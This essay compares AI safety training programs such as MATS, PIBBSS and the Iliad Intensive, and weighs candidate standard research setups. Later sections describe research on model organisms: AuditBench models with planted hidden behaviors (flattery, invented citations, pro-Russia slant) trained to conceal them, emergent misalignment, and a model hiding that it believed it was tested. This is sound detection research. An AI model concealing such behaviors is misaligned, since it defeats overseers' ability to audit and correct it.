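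The same analysis casts doubt on the weight given to machine-learning engineering. Of 480 applicants, 65 had been ranked by a stream. The weights that best predicted those rankings were 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics and zero for machine-learning engineering. These numbers are rough because so few applicants were ranked, and the author suspects that overlap between the skills may explain the zero. Even so, a physicist might have done better under the weights that best matched mentors' choices.

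Applications also accounted for only between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that the summer 2026 score had almost no correlation with the results of a separate work test taken by 87 applicants. Those 87 had already passed the formula, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

Nanda's trainees are an exception. Of the 23 who were also in the central process, nine passed the formula and 14 did not. Streams ranked five of the nine and eight of the 14, almost the same proportion. The numbers are tiny, and Nanda himself may have done much of this ranking. But he had been able to watch these people do research for several weeks, and a mentor may learn more from that than from a score.

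MATS welcomes people without machine-learning experience and reports that many successful fellows came from fields such as mathematics and physics. Applicants without that experience could still be selected under the formula, but they needed much stronger applications. For winter 2027, MATS planned to test empirical applicants on research taste and technical skill, but it has not published how it weights the tests.

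In August 2026 MATS also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months. One track is for experienced researchers from adjacent fields who want to redirect their work toward AI safety. The residency accepts at most 30 people a year across all tracks.

### What alumni say they gained

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. According to the selection site's page on MATS alumni, they attributed the program's effect on them to the following:

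| Benefit | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

No single benefit received more mentions than skill. According to the summary on the same page, connections and credentials dominate and alumni named skill less often, which makes sense only if résumé, connections and references are counted together. Those three received 75 mentions in total, possibly from fewer than 75 people, since respondents may have named more than one benefit.

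Alumni who are doing well were probably more likely to respond. Of the 106 respondents the author could assign to a cohort, about 95% reported working for an AI safety organization. MATS's own figure of 75% is much lower, though it may be based on a different definition of such work.

The 75% figure covers alumni from before 2026, while MATS's earlier figure of 80% covered those who graduated before 2025. The newer figure includes people who finished in 2025 and have had less time to find a job, so the drop does not necessarily mean that MATS has become less effective. MATS caused some of the confusion by later applying the 80% to "alumni" without mentioning the cutoff.

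### MATS on the five features

| Feature | MATS as a whole | Where a stream differs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core method | Absent | Nanda's trainees studied the same techniques in 2023 |
| Standard research setup | Absent | One AI control stream prefers people who know Inspect, which outside groups also use |
| Hands-on practice | Present | |
| Senior mentors in residence | Partial | ARC's fellows work in their mentors' offices |
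| Bonds within the cohort | Present | Remote fellows have fewer chances to form them |

Fellows share an office, meals and housing, and many go on working together. One paper from winter 2024 appears to have five fellows among its authors, and another appears to have four.

Former fellows also become mentors, much as phage students became teachers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's, now leads a team under him at Google DeepMind. Conmy also has his own MATS stream, for which he interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda cannot take. Marius Hobbhahn, another alumnus, leads Apollo Research and mentored a fellow who is now a research manager at MATS.

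### Varied streams or common training

MATS deliberately supports many kinds of research. Its organizers wrote in the 2023–24 retrospective that they wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" because some approaches to alignment may fail. They also worried that favoring one style of research could change what the whole field worked on, since MATS had about 60 fellows at a time in a field of roughly 500 technical researchers. That winter, 52% of the fellows' final presentations were on interpretability, and MATS decided to reduce that share.

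The phage treaty's omission of lysogeny supports this caution. MATS also covers a much wider range of subjects than the phage course did. A mathematician working on the theory of agents would gain little from spending two weeks, a fifth of a ten-week fellowship, on training language models.

But variety makes it harder for fellows to check one another's work. A project from winter 2024 shows what they can do when they study the same thing as other researchers. Niels uit de Bos and his mentor, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, tested three published circuits, including the one that ARENA teaches, by looking for sentences on which each circuit behaved least like the full model. Two of the three, including ARENA's, failed even on ordinary examples of the task they were supposed to explain. The two researchers could discover this because others had already described the circuits in models that anyone could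 run.

Employers seem to want things from training programs that a common technique would not provide. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS recommended steps such as standardized evaluations by mentors and access to the large codebases that companies use.

The strongest argument for common training is that a program that doesn't teach the basics has to admit people who already know them. The 2026 formula did this, which put applicants from distant fields at a disadvantage. Before the fellowship starts, MATS could teach the basics to the empirical fellows who need them, as Nanda did online. This wouldn't take time from anyone's project or impose a method on the theorists. ARENA already teaches most of the material, and MATS recommends it to prospective applicants. MATS could offer places to promising researchers from distant fields on condition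 that they take such a course first.

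## PIBBSS and the Iliad Intensive, programs for researchers from other fields

PIBBSS deliberately recruits people from distant fields, such as ecologists and law professors. MATS's formula for summer 2026 would probably have reduced the research part of their score by 40% because of their field.

Alignment researchers cannot experiment on future AI systems, so some study current models and others prove theorems about idealized agents. PIBBSS supports a third approach, studying intelligent behavior in brains, ant colonies, markets and governments.

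For example, alignment researchers have long compared AI training to evolution. Natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but many people now use contraception. Training could similarly produce an AI system that pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. An evolutionary biologist is well placed to judge how far the comparison holds. In its retrospective on the first fellowship, PIBBSS said it was skeptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted a specific reason for each pairing of another field with alignment.

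### From remote work to a shared office

The 2022 fellows included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists and two economists. They prepared with a six-week reading group on the risks of AI, then spent twelve weeks on separate projects. They met in person at two retreats, and otherwise only if they chose to work from an office in Prague. Fellows in later years spent longer together in person.

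| Run | Fellows | Mentors | Where fellows worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 14 | Wherever they chose, with an optional office in Prague |
| 2023 | 18 | 11 | Remotely at first, then together in Prague for six weeks |
| 2024 | 12 | At least 9 | Together in London for three months |
| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 | Unknown | Together in Cape Town for about three months |

The 2024 fellows worked at LISA, the London office that also hosts ARENA. The fellowship was in London again in summer 2026, when Principles of Intelligence (now PrincInt for short) offered $4,000 a month plus housing support.

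The first winter cohort began in Cape Town in November 2026 and runs until February 2027. Its fellows receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. PIBBSS (2026) invited applications from fields as far from computing as linguistics and media studies. Applicants did not need a project, because the interviews were partly for developing a proposal and finding a mentor. Cape Town presumably has fewer alignment researchers than London, so the fellows may depend more on their mentors and on one another.

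### A lawyer, a biomedical researcher and a mathematician

Gabriel Weil was an assistant professor of law when he joined the 2023 cohort. He worked on tort law, the rules that decide when someone who causes harm must pay for it. These rules work poorly for catastrophes, because a company that caused one could never pay the full damages and no insurer would cover them. Weil proposed punitive damages and strict liability, under which an AI developer pays even if it was careful.

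If an AI system caused $10 million of damage in an accident that could easily have been far worse, ordinary damages would be $10 million. Punitive damages could add a charge for the larger harm the developer had risked, which would give the developer a reason to reduce that risk beforehand. Weil already knew the legal doctrine and had to learn which AI risks it might fit, but he probably did not need to train a neural network. He published the paper, and Principles of Intelligence counts his move into alignment among that year's highlights.

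Matthew Clarke came to the 2024 cohort from biomedical research and had to learn to use the sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many "features," each of which ideally stands for one idea. He found a heavy-tailed pattern in which a few groups of features occur together far more often than the rest. If features occurred independently, two that are each active on 1% of words would be active together on only 0.01%, or one word in 10,000. A researcher who examines features one at a time could miss what a group of them does.

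Clarke was preparing these results for publication when the program reported on them. PIBBSS credits his scientific background with "valuable methodological rigor." That benefit differs from the founders' original idea, since he seems to have brought good experimental habits more than a concept from biology.

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked in the same cohort on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of why training settles on some solutions and not others. The theory gives each solution a score called the free energy, and lower is better. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score is

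F ≈ nL + λ ln n + c

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average error, λ measures the solution's complexity and c is a constant. Liokumovich worked out the constant and other terms beyond the leading ones.

Such terms can matter because the logarithm grows slowly. For example, two solutions might have the same error, but one has λ = 5 and c = 10 while the other has λ = 6 and c = 0. With 1,000 examples, the terms after nL come to 44.5 for the first and 41.4 for the second, so the more complex solution wins, although ignoring the constant would favor the simpler one. With a million examples, they come to 79.1 and 82.9, so the simpler solution wins.

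Liokumovich could apply the mathematics he already knew almost directly, once he knew which problem to apply it to. He planned to keep working with interpretability researchers after the fellowship, and possibly to supervise doctoral students in AI safety. PIBBSS thinks he might not have made this move without the fellowship.

The program chose these three people's work as highlights, so they show what can go well. Matthew Lutz's 2023 project was closer to the founding idea. He had studied collective behavior in predatory army ants, and he ran experiments to find out what groups of language models can do that a single, more powerful model cannot. It is harder to tell what projects like his achieved. One fellow from the same year learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some may be useless in interpretability. This is a modest result, but no one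 could have known it without trying the methods.

### Where the first cohort struggled

PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of its 20 fellows in 2022 made interesting progress on a promising line of research. A fellow's chance of doing so depended a good deal on which part of alignment they chose.

About eleven fellows worked on general questions, such as what it means for a system to have goals, and around half of their projects made progress. Philosophers and complexity scientists already discuss such questions in much the same terms as alignment researchers, so they could start quickly.

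About five other fellows tried to apply ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to current machine learning. They found it harder, because they had to work out what in a neural network might correspond to something like a population or a selection pressure. Mentors were also less excited by these projects afterward. The projects that did well were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning, and the organizers admitted they had not taught the others enough.

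They planned to teach more of it and to give more weight to experience when selecting people for such projects. Like the MATS formula, selecting for experience works against newcomers from distant fields, the people PIBBSS exists to bring in.

The PIBBSS organizers were disappointed by how little the 2022 fellows published during the program. Many fellows had their academic careers in mind and waited to publish a full paper, when a short online post would have let others criticize the idea sooner. In 2023 the organizers asked for three written reports, at the start, middle and end, and added a public symposium. They were much happier with that year's output.

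Mentors remained scarce. A handful of the 2023 fellows had none. The organizers thought this worked well because they had picked people who could manage alone. Some of the mentored fellows also needed little help. One mentor said that in their meetings the fellow mostly reported the week's findings and the mentor encouraged him to carry on. In 2024, six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10.

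These are good reviews, but they don't show that PIBBSS has learned to match newcomers with mentors. Fellows with little research experience had a harder time in 2022, and the next cohort had about three more years of experience on average. Experienced researchers can do more with a poorly matched mentor than newcomers can, so the program may have reduced the problem by admitting people it affects less.

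The 2024 retrospective recommends better cohesion within the cohort and more technical support for experiments. That year's twelve fellows included a journalist preparing to write about AI safety, a philosopher asking whether language models are conscious, and Liokumovich, who worked on asymptotic expansions. Fellows working on such different subjects can hardly check one another's work, even if they get along.

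### A month of mathematics at Iliad

Iliad, the group for mathematical alignment research, offers something closer to a bench course for theorists. It grew out of a six-week residency that PIBBSS and Iliad (2025) announced for January 2026. The residency listed 35 possible research directions, from voting theory to the geometry of neural networks, and each resident was supposed to leave with a proposal to send to funders. According to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), the organizers then developed the residency into the Iliad Intensive, a taught course of about a month, and the Iliad Fellowship, about three months of mentored research. Iliad ran the summer 2026 fellowship with Principles of Intelligence.

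The first Intensive took place at LISA in April 2026, with 16 participants from 40 applicants. Iliad describes it as similar to ARENA, but with more mathematics and less coding. Participants covered a new topic on each of 20 days, working from ten to six with about six and a half hours of learning. The topics fall into five groups: the alignment problem, the theory of learning, interpretability, agents, and safety guarantees. About 20 people helped write the materials, which are now public. One day covers singular learning theory, including the free energy formula that Liokumovich extended.

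Another day covers debate, a form of scalable oversight, which participants in ARENA 8.0 had wanted to learn about. Suppose two AI systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, too many for a person to check. The judge asks both for their result after step 500,000. If their answers differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and otherwise it began in the second. The judge keeps halving the disputed part, and after 20 rounds only one step is left, which a person can check.

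Participants prove how far this idea extends in theory, then study where it fails. Most real questions do not divide neatly into steps that a judge can check. A debater may also give an argument so tangled that the honest opponent cannot find the mistake, despite knowing the argument is wrong.

Iliad (2026) reports that participants generally liked the course and would recommend it, but that the teaching was uneven and the choice of topics did not convince everyone. An organizer of Dovetail, another fellowship, added the course materials to its reading list and commented that people really liked them.

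### Who gets a common core

The Intensive gives its participants much of what PIBBSS fellows lack, including shared exercises and a common vocabulary, though most of the course would have been of little use to Weil. Iliad selects people by mathematical strength, usually those with degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The bar was fairly low in April. Iliad told one person who had taken undergraduate calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis, that this would probably have been enough. A mathematically trained ecologist might therefore have gotten in, though competition has since increased.

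The people who struggled most in the first PIBBSS cohort applied ideas from other sciences to machine learning without knowing much about machine learning. ARENA would probably serve such people better than the Iliad Intensive, which spends only one day on the practical skills of training networks. The Intensive is most useful to people like Liokumovich, who can already read the proofs but may not know which theorems alignment researchers need.

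Even mathematicians do not all practice the same things. On the reinforcement learning day in April, participants could either prove results about the subject or work through ARENA's coding exercises. Iliad also expects topics to vary between runs.

Not all Iliad fellows take the Intensive first. The autumn 2026 fellowship and the September Intensive began on the same day in the same building, and Iliad let fellows drop in on the lectures. But the Intensive is close to a requirement for applicants with little experience in mathematical research. Iliad told one such applicant that the fellowship is hard to enter without either that experience or doing well in the course. Like Neel Nanda's training phase at MATS, the course gives organizers a month to watch people work before choosing them.

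Iliad announced three more fellowship cohorts to start between October and December 2026, saying that advanced AI may arrive soon and that new researchers are needed before then.

### Both programs on the five features

| Feature | PIBBSS fellowship | Iliad Intensive |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core method | Absent | Partial |
| Standard research setup | Absent | Partial |
| Hands-on practice | Present | At least partial |
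| Senior mentors in residence | Partial | Partial |
| Bonds within the cohort | Partial | Partial |

Iliad gets "partial" for its core because some of its techniques, such as those of interpretability, are widely used, while others are used by only a few small groups. It also gets "partial" for a standard setup because its participants, like ARENA's, share objects and measurements during exercises. This rating does not depend on whether theorists need such a setup.

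PIBBSS fellows spend most of their time on their own research. Iliad participants solve problems and write code, but they also have lectures, readings and discussions. In April the organizers were still experimenting with the balance.

The rating for PIBBSS's mentors is based on evidence from 2023, when at least one mentor spent a week in Prague and wished the visit had been longer. Iliad's participants had established researchers around them at LISA, but many of the course's teachers came only as guests.

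PIBBSS has some evidence that its fellows form lasting bonds. The 2022 program led to three to five long-term collaborations, and one 2023 fellow reported doing research with five people they would not otherwise have worked with. But those cohorts spent much of the program apart, and the organizers were not satisfied with the cohesion of the 2024 cohort, which was together throughout. The Intensive is too recent to have similar evidence.

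### Common training and the outside perspective

PIBBSS could require every fellow to take a course like ARENA's or Iliad's first. The 2022 results are the best argument for this. A biologist who has trained a few networks can discard a bad analogy in an afternoon instead of waiting for a mentor, and mentors are scarce. Fellows with a common method could also help one another, as the pairs in the phage course did. A short course doesn't necessarily erase what people already know, either. For example, after three weeks of lab work, Gunther Stent still treated antiserum as a problem that called for an equation.

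The argument against starts from how little of alignment anyone has explored. Edmund Lau and colleagues at UK AISI estimate in *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, their write-up of a 2025 talk by Geoffrey Irving, that people have put only a few thousand person-years into the field, mostly into a handful of approaches. They therefore think a new angle is more likely to transform alignment than to transform a mature field. They point to public-key cryptography, which rests on a few core ideas, such as that some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse. If alignment needs an idea like that, organizers should hesitate before teaching every newcomer to think as the field already does.

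A course also passes on assumptions. Iliad's materials include a well-known argument about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone could charge it a small fee for each swap until it ended up with what it started with and less money. The stated conclusion is that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must act as if it were maximizing a single numerical score. A reader who had published a criticism of this conclusion was surprised to find it stated without mention of the objection, and another reader agreed with the criticism. The course examines elsewhere what happens when some of the underlying assumptions fail, but a newcomer who meets the argument on one crowded day could easily take it as settled.

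There is little evidence on either side. The link between fellows' success in 2022 and their knowledge of machine learning comes from about five projects, and the fellows who had that knowledge may have been better suited to those projects in other ways. A month's teaching also might not have helped the other fellows to the same extent.

The 2024 cohort is weak evidence that outsiders drift toward mainstream research. Compared with the year before, fellows worked more on present-day machine learning, had closer ties to the AI safety community and produced work nearer to publication. The organizers then planned to restore the diversity of research directions, which they called "the usual strength of our program." Fellows' interests may have changed during their months among alignment researchers at LISA. But the organizers had also admitted more senior people, and may simply have chosen different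 projects.

PIBBSS could investigate this using the reports fellows wrote at the start, middle and end of the 2023 program. An outside reader could check how often fellows abandoned an idea from their home discipline, and whether that was because the idea had failed or because a standard topic was easier to finish. Iliad could ask reviewers to rate fellows' work without knowing who had taken the Intensive. The comparison would be imperfect, since fellows who skipped the course usually have more research experience, but it would cost very little.

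It seems sensible to fit the training to each fellow's project. Someone who wants to apply population genetics to neural networks should probably train a network first, while a legal scholar can spend that time on the law. Fellows could also write down their original idea before the course begins, so that they and their mentors notice if it disappears.

Lau and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers do more of the work by restating their problems in the language of each discipline. But anyone who restates an alignment problem for ecologists must first learn some ecology and must know which parts of the problem the new version leaves out.

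## Candidates for a standard research setup in alignment

By 1946, the phage treaty had settled which viruses a newcomer to phage research should use. Someone who wants to study the inside of a language model today must choose among many models, several software libraries and many ways of scoring the results, and other groups may choose differently at each step. Nobody seems to have negotiated a similar agreement for alignment, but researchers have published models and tools that separate groups already use, and some of these could become standard through custom.

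### What the phage setup provided

The T phages and strain B had five useful properties, which can serve as criteria for a standard setup in alignment:

1. Everyone had the same object. An experiment on T4 in Nashville and one in New York used the same virus.
2. The object was cheap. A laboratory needed little more than bacteria, broth and plates.
3. Results came fast. An infection took less than an hour, and researchers could usually count plaques by the next day.
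4. Researchers could count the outcome, so two groups could compare numbers instead of impressions.
5. Findings carried over to the systems that mattered. In 1952, for example, Hershey and Martha Chase used T2 to show that DNA carries a phage's hereditary information, and DNA does the same in cells.

Researchers can easily check the first four before starting research. The fifth was a gamble in 1944, and lysogeny shows that studying the T phages could not reveal everything even about other phages. The gamble is harder for alignment researchers, because many of them want to know about systems that nobody has built yet.

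### Small models and common software

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up about a quarter of a gigabyte, so it runs on a laptop. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, made Pythia, a series of models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order, so researchers can use it to study the effect of size alone.

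They also need software to look inside the models. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two main approaches. TransformerLens, by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, rebuilds each model so that corresponding parts have the same name. Somebody has to adapt each new kind of model by hand, and the rebuilt version's numbers may differ slightly from the original's. NNsight, by Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, runs the original code, which keeps the numbers exact, but part names vary between models. Dumas, who lists MATS among his affiliations, wrote nnterp to give NNsight uniform names across more than 50 model variants.

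Common software can also spread mistakes. Hugging Face maintains the code library that NNsight relies on, and one update changed the format in which Llama and Qwen models return their internal values. According to Dumas, this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, where the code kept running but did the wrong thing. Such bugs are harder to notice than the failure Mark Adams had when he grew T5 without calcium, because he got no phages at all and so knew that something was wrong.

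In August 2026 Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the inside of models, released another library, interp-engine, which offers 34 standard measuring points in every model it supports. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports that the developers compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models, and found and helped fix several errors in the other tools. So the software is becoming more uniform, although the number of libraries is still growing.

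Groups do study the same few models. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark with a public leaderboard, compares interpretability methods on GPT-2 small and three larger models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) repeated an earlier study of what determines whether a model outputs a learned fact or a false statement from the prompt. It used the same two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B, and the same library, TransformerLens, then added a Llama model. Even so, the team had to collect the original code from several places and repair many scripts.

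Agreement on how to score the results is less advanced. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose common measures, including two for circuits:

necessity = 1 − (score with the circuit switched off ÷ score of the whole model)

sufficiency = score with everything else switched off ÷ score of the whole model

Suppose a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by an average of 3.4 points (the averages here are invented). The preference falls to 0.7 with the circuit switched off and to 2.6 with only the circuit left on. The circuit's necessity is then 1 − 0.7 ÷ 3.4, or 0.79, and its sufficiency is 2.6 ÷ 3.4, or 0.76. A second group should get the same figures if it uses the same sentences and switches parts off in the same way. But nobody has established how high a score should count as success. Barez and colleagues call their proposal "a starting point for standardisation,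 not a final answer."

GPT-2 small easily meets the first three criteria and can meet the fourth, but it is weak on the fifth. *MIB* warns that a model this small may work in qualitatively different ways from larger ones.

### Gemma Scope, a published set of features

Matthew Clarke's project at PIBBSS used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features. Training one takes much more computing power than using one, and two groups that train their own on the same model may get different features. Google DeepMind's interpretability team dealt with both problems by publishing sets of trained autoencoders for Gemma, the company's family of open-weight models.

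The first Gemma Scope appeared in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a larger set of interpretability tools for every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The set covers every layer of each model and includes transcoders, which imitate what part of a layer computes. To make it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, which few universities could do.

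Outside groups have adopted Gemma Scope 2. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested the short descriptions that AI models write for its features, and chose it to audit the tools "practitioners actually use." The paper found its main pattern in three sizes of Gemma and a similar one in a Llama model with a different set of features.

Two groups that both use Gemma Scope may be using different feature sets or different versions. For most people, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends sets of about 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at a time. The study of descriptions used sets of 16,384, with 10 to 20 active. Its researchers checked that this choice did not affect their main result, but readers cannot assume the same of every study. In October 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used Gemma Scope 2, while *Inference and learning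 in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) still used the first version.

Some research on these shared features casts doubt on them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise," or units that the model already had. A year earlier, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with the first Gemma Scope. Although these findings weaken the case for the tool, they support publishing it, because separate groups could test whether the same features were worth having.

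### Inspect, software without a common object

Two biologists may use the same brand of microscope to study different viruses. TransformerLens and NNsight are likewise instruments, while GPT-2 small and Gemma Scope are things to study. Inspect, which UK AISI released as free software in 2024, is also a kind of instrument.

An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts. A dataset contains the questions or tasks, a solver determines how the model works on them (for instance, whether it may use tools), and a scorer grades the answers. A newcomer who has learned Inspect, at ARENA for example, can read and run other people's evaluations.

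Suppose two groups use Inspect to measure sycophancy in the same model. One counts every answer that agrees with a user's false statement. The other counts only answers in which the model first gives the right answer and then abandons it when the user objects. The first might report 30% and the second 8% (invented numbers) without either making a mistake. To compare their results, they would also need to use the same questions, solver and scorer.

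UK AISI helps with this by maintaining a public collection of ready-made evaluations. Any of these could become a standard measurement, but most serve a particular purpose, and developers may train later models on the published questions, deliberately or not. Inspect itself meets the criteria of speed and countability well, but it doesn't specify which model to study, and researchers still have to pay to run large models.

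### AuditBench and other models with planted flaws

Some researchers train a model to have a known bad behavior so they can test methods for finding or removing it. They call such a model a "model organism," a term borrowed from biology.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Edward Turner and colleagues soon produced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters and released those models. Other groups could then study the effect with little compute, but everyone who used these models already knew what was wrong with them.

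A test of detection needs a variety of flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team included people from Anthropic, its fellowship program and MATS.

The team trained each behavior into models in two ways. Some models learned from sample conversations that showed the behavior, and others from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models readily disclosed the behavior when asked, so the team trained them not to, using two methods. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

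An AI agent then investigated each model, using ordinary conversation and at most one additional tool, and ended with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An AI judge decided whether any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, in which another AI model wrote many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

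Tools that examine a model's internals generally helped less, with some exceptions. One set of models argued against AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. For a version trained on documents, the agent found this behavior in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone, and in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder.

AuditBench satisfies the first and fourth criteria better than the other candidates, because everyone can use the same models and the outcome is a success rate. However, it needs more computing power. The main versions have 70 billion parameters, which take up about 140 gigabytes, and the full comparison (56 models, 13 tool arrangements, 16 attempts each) requires 11,648 investigations. Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions with 14 billion parameters.

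Users may need to check the models first. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller ones for a different experiment. To pass, a model had to show its flaw in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed. This was one group's threshold, but it means two groups could get different results if they use different models from the same published set.

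### Two groups and one set of models

In a hypothetical example, one group develops method X for detecting planted flaws and another develops method Y. Each group first tests its method on 20 models it trained itself. Later, both test their methods on a shared set of 40 models, half of which learned their flaws from documents and half from sample conversations.

| Flaws found | Method X | Method Y |
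|---|---|---|
| Each group's own 20 models | 16 (80%) | 9 (45%) |
| Common set, 20 models trained on documents | 15 (75%) | 13 (65%) |
| Common set, 20 models trained on conversations | 3 (15%) | 9 (45%) |
| Common set, all 40 models | 18 (45%) | 22 (55%) |

X scores far higher than Y in the separate tests, but that may be because the first group trained models with obvious flaws, and nobody can tell from the two percentages. On the common set, Y does slightly better overall, and X is good mainly at finding flaws that came from documents.

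The groups can also compare their results model by model. Suppose both methods found the flaw in 14 models, neither found it in another 14, only X found it in four, and only Y found it in eight. If the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to eight would happen by chance about 39% of the time, so Y's lead is weak evidence that it is the better method.

But suppose that among the models trained on conversations, Y alone succeeded on seven and X alone on one. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 7% of the time. A third group could train more models on conversations to find out whether the difference is real. It could also test a method Z on the common set without rerunning X or Y.

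This works only if the groups agree on the measurement as well as the models. AuditBench's agent gets ten guesses, so a group that allowed only one would report a lower success rate with the same method.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that emerges gradually. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting the flaw matters. They did the work at LASR Labs, another training program, based in London.

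The researchers gave small models three harmless habits: believing false claims about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used up to seven training methods for each habit, adjusting them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the habits with several interpretability tools, including an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity.

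The oracle's accuracy averaged 41.1% on models that had learned a habit directly and 16.3% on models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers. It averaged 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into part of a model's regular training, which is probably closer to how a natural flaw would arise. A method can therefore look good or bad depending on how the test models were made.

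Szablewski and colleagues treat this as a reason to build better test sets. They recommend planting each flaw in many ways, matching the rate at which the models show it, and reporting that rate. They also published their models, including 96 that learned by imitation. A more varied set would make it harder for a method to succeed by exploiting one kind of training, but it would still contain only planted flaws.

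Researchers can partly check this with flaws that nobody planted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. The tool helped an AI agent investigate a deliberately misaligned model. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Those cases had no known answers to check against, so the team had to confirm them by other methods. One tool's success on both kinds of problem is encouraging, but researchers would need many such paired results to show that scores on planted flaws predict success on natural ones.

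### Wentworth's objection

A standard setup makes some questions much easier to answer than others, and researchers may drift toward the easy ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most of the field already has. He calls this "streetlighting," after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

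Wentworth describes two ways researchers end up on easier problems. In the first, a newcomer named Alice works on a hard problem, correctly realizes that she is getting nowhere and leaves it. Bob picks an easier problem, produces something tangible and gets more funding. The field can fill up with people like Bob even if everyone acts reasonably. In the second, a researcher glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and turns to something easier almost without noticing. Her colleagues treat the easier work as useful, so she doesn't reconsider.

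A fast, countable standard would make things even easier for Bob. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and let them form a mostly separate community. Delbrück's circle was similar, and it succeeded with about the simplest organism it could find. Able physicists look for an easy case that still contains the difficulty they care about, which isn't necessarily the hardest version of the problem. Phages were such a case because they copy themselves.

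A planted flaw may not contain the difficulty Wentworth cares about. His example is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. This is hardest when the system might have tampered with the sensors people would use to check its answers. AuditBench works because its makers know every answer in advance, so it cannot fully represent a situation in which nobody knows the answers.

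On the other hand, a common test can make failure harder to overlook. On AuditBench's hardest group of models, no tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. If Bob worked on those models for six months, he would struggle to believe that he was making progress. Wentworth also assumes that most researchers are streetlighting and leaves the evidence to other essays. His account of the incentives is plausible even if he exaggerates how many researchers follow them. A standard for detecting flaws would therefore be useful, but funders who judged all alignment research by it would probably drive away the people Wentworth wants to attract.

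### Old models and closed ones

AuditBench's main models are versions of Llama 3.3, which came out in 2024, and developers have since released much more capable systems. Researchers who worked on the phage T4 did not have stronger versions of it coming out every few months.

An old model is still good for comparing two methods, and GPT-2 small gives the same numbers as it did in 2019. Age matters more when researchers draw conclusions about models in general. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, gives a cautionary example. Early interpretability researchers, including him, often studied an image model called InceptionV1 and could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. This helped convince much of the field that networks use the same neuron for unrelated ideas. Sparse autoencoders are a way of separating those ideas.

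Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now blames flaws in InceptionV1's design and weak tools. In a model with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He presents his explanation as a working hypothesis, and what counts as "easy to interpret" is partly subjective. If he is right, the peculiarities of one popular model misled researchers for years. The obvious precaution is to include several dissimilar models in any standard, as *MIB* does, and to replace some of them regularly.

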